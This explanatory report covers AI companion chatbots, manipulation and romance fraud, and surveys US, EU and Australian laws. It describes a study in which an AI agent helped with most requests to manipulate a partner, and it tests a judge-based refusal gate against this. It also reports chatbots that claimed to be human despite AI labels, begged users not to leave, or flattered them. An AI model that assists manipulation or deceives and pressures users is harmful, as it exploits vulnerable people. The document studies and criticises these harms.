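### Will an AI agent help someone manipulate a partner?

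An assistant that helps with relationships has to support people who fear manipulation without helping those who want to manipulate. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen wrote 110 requests to test this in *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026). Half were written as if from would-be manipulators who wanted help with, for example, keeping someone emotionally dependent or hiding inconsistencies in a story. The other half were written as if from possible victims asking about warning signs and boundaries.

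The researchers tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. It used the open-weight model Llama 3.2, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged its answers. The agent gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulative requests. Adding a general safety instruction reduced this only to 60%, and the agent often softened its wording while still helping with the plan.

Tan and colleagues then added a gate, which replaces an answer with a refusal if the judge labels it as helping with manipulation. The judge labeled no answers harmful after that, but this was almost guaranteed because the gate relied on the same judge's scores. In a version that had no information about who was asking, the gate blocked 39 answers, the same number the judge had labeled harmful. A separate model, GPT-5.4, also labeled no answers harmful after gating, which is better evidence that the gate works.

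The judge's standard for harm is uncertain. Three people labelled 60 of the answers, and their agreement on which were harmful scored 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main test, the gate was also given information about which requests came from manipulators, which a real product would have to work out. Without that information, it wrongly blocked one answer to a victim, who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that nobody else understood them. The blocked answer had correctly explained that this was isolating language.

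One small open-weight model can't show how commercial assistants behave. A scammer who runs an agent on their own computer could remove the gate. The gate would be more useful to companies that host agents for other people, provided they check that it doesn't turn victims away.

### Privacy, and warnings that victims reject

A tool that judges a whole conversation has to read all of it. Romantic messages describe illnesses and family quarrels and include intimate photographs, and half of them come from the other person, who may be innocent and has not agreed to the scan. Adnan and colleagues chose open-weight models so that the operator could avoid sending conversations to an AI company. But their main model has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a phone, so most users would still have to trust someone else's server.

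Dating platforms can avoid some of this by checking accounts. Liu and colleagues cite work that combines photographs, profile text and other data to spot suspicious accounts at registration. A platform that reads messages has little time to act before the conversation moves to an encrypted app. After that, scanning would have to happen on the user's own device. Letting people choose which conversations to submit is the least intrusive option, but it works only if the target has doubts.

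Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviewed how banks handle romance fraud. The FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* reports that victims hid the true reason for a payment in 42% of the cases it examined. A bank's pop-up asking why a customer is making a payment will not catch someone who lies to protect the relationship. One victim, Jean Booth, kept paying even after she had found the couple whose photographs her scammer was using.

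The UK Financial Conduct Authority's romance fraud review covered six firms and found that trained staff could help by questioning a customer's explanation, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK FCA publishes findings from romance fraud multi-firm review*. A person can notice that a story doesn't make sense and ask a follow-up question without ridiculing the customer. Software could help by flagging payments for staff to ask about.

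Warnings are probably most useful before a target becomes attached to the scammer. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) describes a chatbot that lets older adults practise spotting simulated scams, including by advising an imaginary victim. People may find it easier to recognise a fraud when helping someone else, because they don't have to admit they have been fooled.

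## What the law now requires

Several American states and the European Union now require some safeguards that companies used to adopt by choice, such as telling users they are talking to an AI and having crisis protocols. The strictest rules protect only children, and hardly any would hinder romance scammers.

### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a product can do, not on how its maker sells it, so ChatGPT probably counts. The act excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service or technical help, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can't discuss mental health or anything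 outside the game.

A company must clearly tell users that its chatbot is AI if a "reasonable person" would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. This test works well for fake dating profiles, but less well for cases like that of Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who set out to meet Big sis Billie. Meta could have argued that a reasonable person would have noticed the AI label. The main problem in his case was that the chatbot contradicted the label, which the act doesn't expressly forbid.

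The company must also have a crisis protocol that includes referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a service such as a hotline. This applies to adults as well as children. But the minimum is low, since the act doesn't require a person to review the conversation or check whether the user got help.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging the user to engage in sexual conduct. A company that never asks users' ages may not know which users are minors.

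From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The act doesn't let them add the number of users to this report, which makes the figures hard to compare. A company with 10,000 referrals among a million users would look worse than one with 5,000 among 100,000, although the second company's rate would be five times as high. The count also can't show how many people in distress the software missed.

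Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. The fixed sum helps when the harm is hard to value in money, but the person suing still has to show that the violation caused an injury.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An industry coalition opposed the bill, and the signed act contains neither measure. Replika's levels and daily rewards therefore don't violate the act.

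### New York's notices for every user

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. Its crisis protocol is similar to California's (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025), but its disclosure rule is broader. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025), companies must notify users of any age at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues.

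Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. WSHU (2025) reports that fines help fund suicide prevention.

The three-hour reminder will probably reach very few people. In OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT. Some people spend far longer on companion apps, but even someone who chats for two hours every evening would see only the opening notice.

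### Stricter rules for children

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, he promised to find an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, a less strict bill that he signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and that OpenAI supported it.

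The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, companies that admit children must limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and most long-term memory. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
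- simulating romantic interest
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- using flattery out of proportion to the context

Much of this list matches what researchers found on companion apps. The rule on breaks would probably cover the replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, but only when the user is a child.

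Under the act, if a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents. A company must not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, which is a sensible exception because some children are in distress over what happens at home.

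The act also requires independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing products. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and that probably includes the makers of most specialist companion apps.

California may also have accidentally left a gap in its protections for children. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. GovBuddy notes that most California acts take effect on the following 1 January. If SB 1119 does too, California will not require three-hour reminders for children in the first half of 2027, although the general disclosure rule and the crisis protocol will remain.

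A stricter law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, with narrow exceptions for business uses. It bars 12 kinds of feature for minors, including flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and any suggestion that the chatbot is a living person or character.

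In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Jim Steyer of the watchdog group Common Sense Media calls the New York law the country's strongest on children's AI safety. Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. On flattery, for example, the law doesn't distinguish between praising a child's homework and praising everything the child does.

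The rule on memory could even make a chatbot less safe. It bars the use of personal or health information that a minor gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session, with no stated exception for safety. Sewell Setzer's last messages looked alarming mainly because of what he had allegedly discussed before. A company might fear that using earlier chats to recognise a crisis would break the law. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

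### Other states, and companies' influence on their laws

Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* finds that all 12 laws require disclosure that the bot is an AI. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain relationships. Connecticut's SB 5 and the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business tools. These broader definitions make it harder for a company to escape the rules by calling its companion an assistant, but they can also impose duties on products that nobody uses for comfort.

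Companies have tried to influence these definitions and exceptions. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in September that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes very similar bills in six states, which resembled Oregon's law but added exemptions that would shield AI companies from liability in some circumstances. Google intervened on at least three of the bills.

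Colorado, one of the six states, now has a companion chatbot law. Its legislature passed a chatbot bill that the industry backed and that parents urged the governor to veto, according to *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* by the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group.

Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, explains that companies that pay for safeguards usually want their competitors to face the same costs. A company's support therefore doesn't mean a law is weak. The law's exemptions are better evidence of its strength than its supporters are.

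### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company intended it.

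A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Dementia would probably count as a disability. Loneliness and bereavement are less clear, because the act doesn't list them and they may not legally count as a social situation.

The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. A teaser that keeps someone chatting for another 82 seconds is manipulative but would hardly meet it, whereas a companion chatbot that persuaded an isolated person to spend their savings on it might.

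Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The act's introductory text adds that providers should consider the needs of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. That makes the exception somewhat safer for vulnerable users than California's "reasonable person" test.

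The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Main protection | Who is covered | Start date | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Regular AI notices, crisis protocol | All users | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | AI notice if users would be misled, crisis protocol | All users, with extra duties for known minors | 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue |
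| New York, S. 9051-B | Ban on 12 features | Minors | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | Time limits, risk assessments, limits on emotional claims | Minors | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can sue |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on harmful manipulation | Everyone | 2 February 2025 | Fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
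| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI disclosure | Everyone | 2 August 2026 | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Fines and inquiries

The clearest penalty so far against a companion app came under an older privacy law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, more than two years after ordering it to stop processing Italians' data. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that inadequate age checks were among the reasons. The fine was for how the company handled personal data, not for making users dependent on the app.

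In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders gather information and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. Scrutiny from the FTC and Congress influenced the state bills that followed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

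The FTC has also received complaints, though it doesn't have to act on them. In January 2025 three advocacy groups accused Replika of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. Later that year the Consumer Federation of America and its allies complained about characters that posed as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's services.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a newer, broader investigation in September 2026. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* says the agency confirmed it but declined to comment further. The investigation concerns dangers to consumers in general, so it may or may not deal with emotional harm.

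### A companion app and a scam persona

New York's and California's companion laws clearly apply to Replika. New York requires it to tell every user that it is an AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. But neither state's companion laws would stop it from pleading with an adult who says goodbye to stay. If Replika admits only adults, California's new rules for children mostly require it to check users' ages and publish how it does so.

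Disclosure laws do almost nothing about "Ella", the Singaporean woman whom a trafficked worker in Myanmar pretended to be. A person was typing as Ella with help from AI software, so a notice that she was a machine would have been false. If a chatbot had played her alone, the criminals would have ignored the duty to disclose it, because they were already committing fraud, which carries much heavier penalties.

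The AI personas in the studio's fake dating apps probably met California's definition of a companion chatbot, and reasonable people did think they were human. Californian users who could show an injury might have a claim. Collecting damages from a studio in China would be difficult, though app stores and payment companies are easier to reach.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires businesses in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, to report what they learn and to respond to victims. The government chose to start with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, including social media and messaging services. Serious breaches can lead to fines of more than A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from a business that failed in its duties.

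Information sharing is probably the part of the law most useful against romance-baiting. A messaging service may see a new relationship, while the bank sees only a payment to an unfamiliar account, so neither has much evidence alone. But "reasonable steps" may not help a victim who lies to the bank, as many did in the British regulator's review. The first industries the law covers don't include companies that supply AI models, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both found scammers by examining their own users' accounts.

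### Do repeated reminders help?

The evidence on reminders is mostly indirect. A notice should help people who don't know they are talking to a machine, such as the volunteers in the trust experiment.

Most companion users already know they are talking to a chatbot. People who knew this still bonded with ELIZA and were swayed by flattering advice, so a notice every three hours is unlikely to change much for companion users.

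Reminders could also deepen the distress of isolated people by drawing attention to the human company they lack, as the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026. Someone who has just described suicidal thoughts to the only listener they trust might take "I am not human" as a rejection. This concern is plausible, but the effect has not been measured, and it has to be weighed against the danger of leaving someone like Wongbandue deceived.

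A notice at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks would avoid most of this risk. Researchers could test the remaining risk by randomly assigning adult volunteers to get a reminder to take a break, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, both or neither. California's law combined the two reminders in a single message, although they may have quite different effects.

### Free speech, privacy and adult choice

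Rules about what a chatbot may write can be challenged under the First Amendment, and the judge in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death left open whether chatbot output counts as speech. Parsons expects challenges if states pass more restrictive laws. New York's ban on personal opinions and flattery looks more open to challenge than a requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI, because the ban restricts a much wider range of content.

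The law's breadth is also a practical problem. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring and accessibility tools. The final law still seems to cover a tutor that can discuss other subjects, and it bars chatbots from implying that they are authority figures, a category that usually includes teachers.

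Rules for children also affect adults' privacy, because a company can't treat children differently without estimating everyone's age. New York requires companies to offer more than one way to prove age, and at least one must either avoid government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must delete the age data after the check. That reduces the risk of a leak, but some people will still be reluctant to prove their age before discussing something private.

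In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification, content restrictions and outright bans, preferring transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls do little to protect children whose parents don't know about the app.

California lets companies avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. An adult on such a service would face a two-hour daily limit and a companion that doesn't store most of what they tell it, unless they proved their age. These restrictions would be a real loss for a housebound person who values the companion, and the trials on loneliness don't show enough harm to the average adult to justify them.

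Some protections would burden adults much less. Few people want a chatbot that sincerely claims to be human when asked, invites them to a real address or begs them not to leave. A rule against these behaviors could include an exception for role play the user has chosen, and companies could follow it without knowing users' ages.
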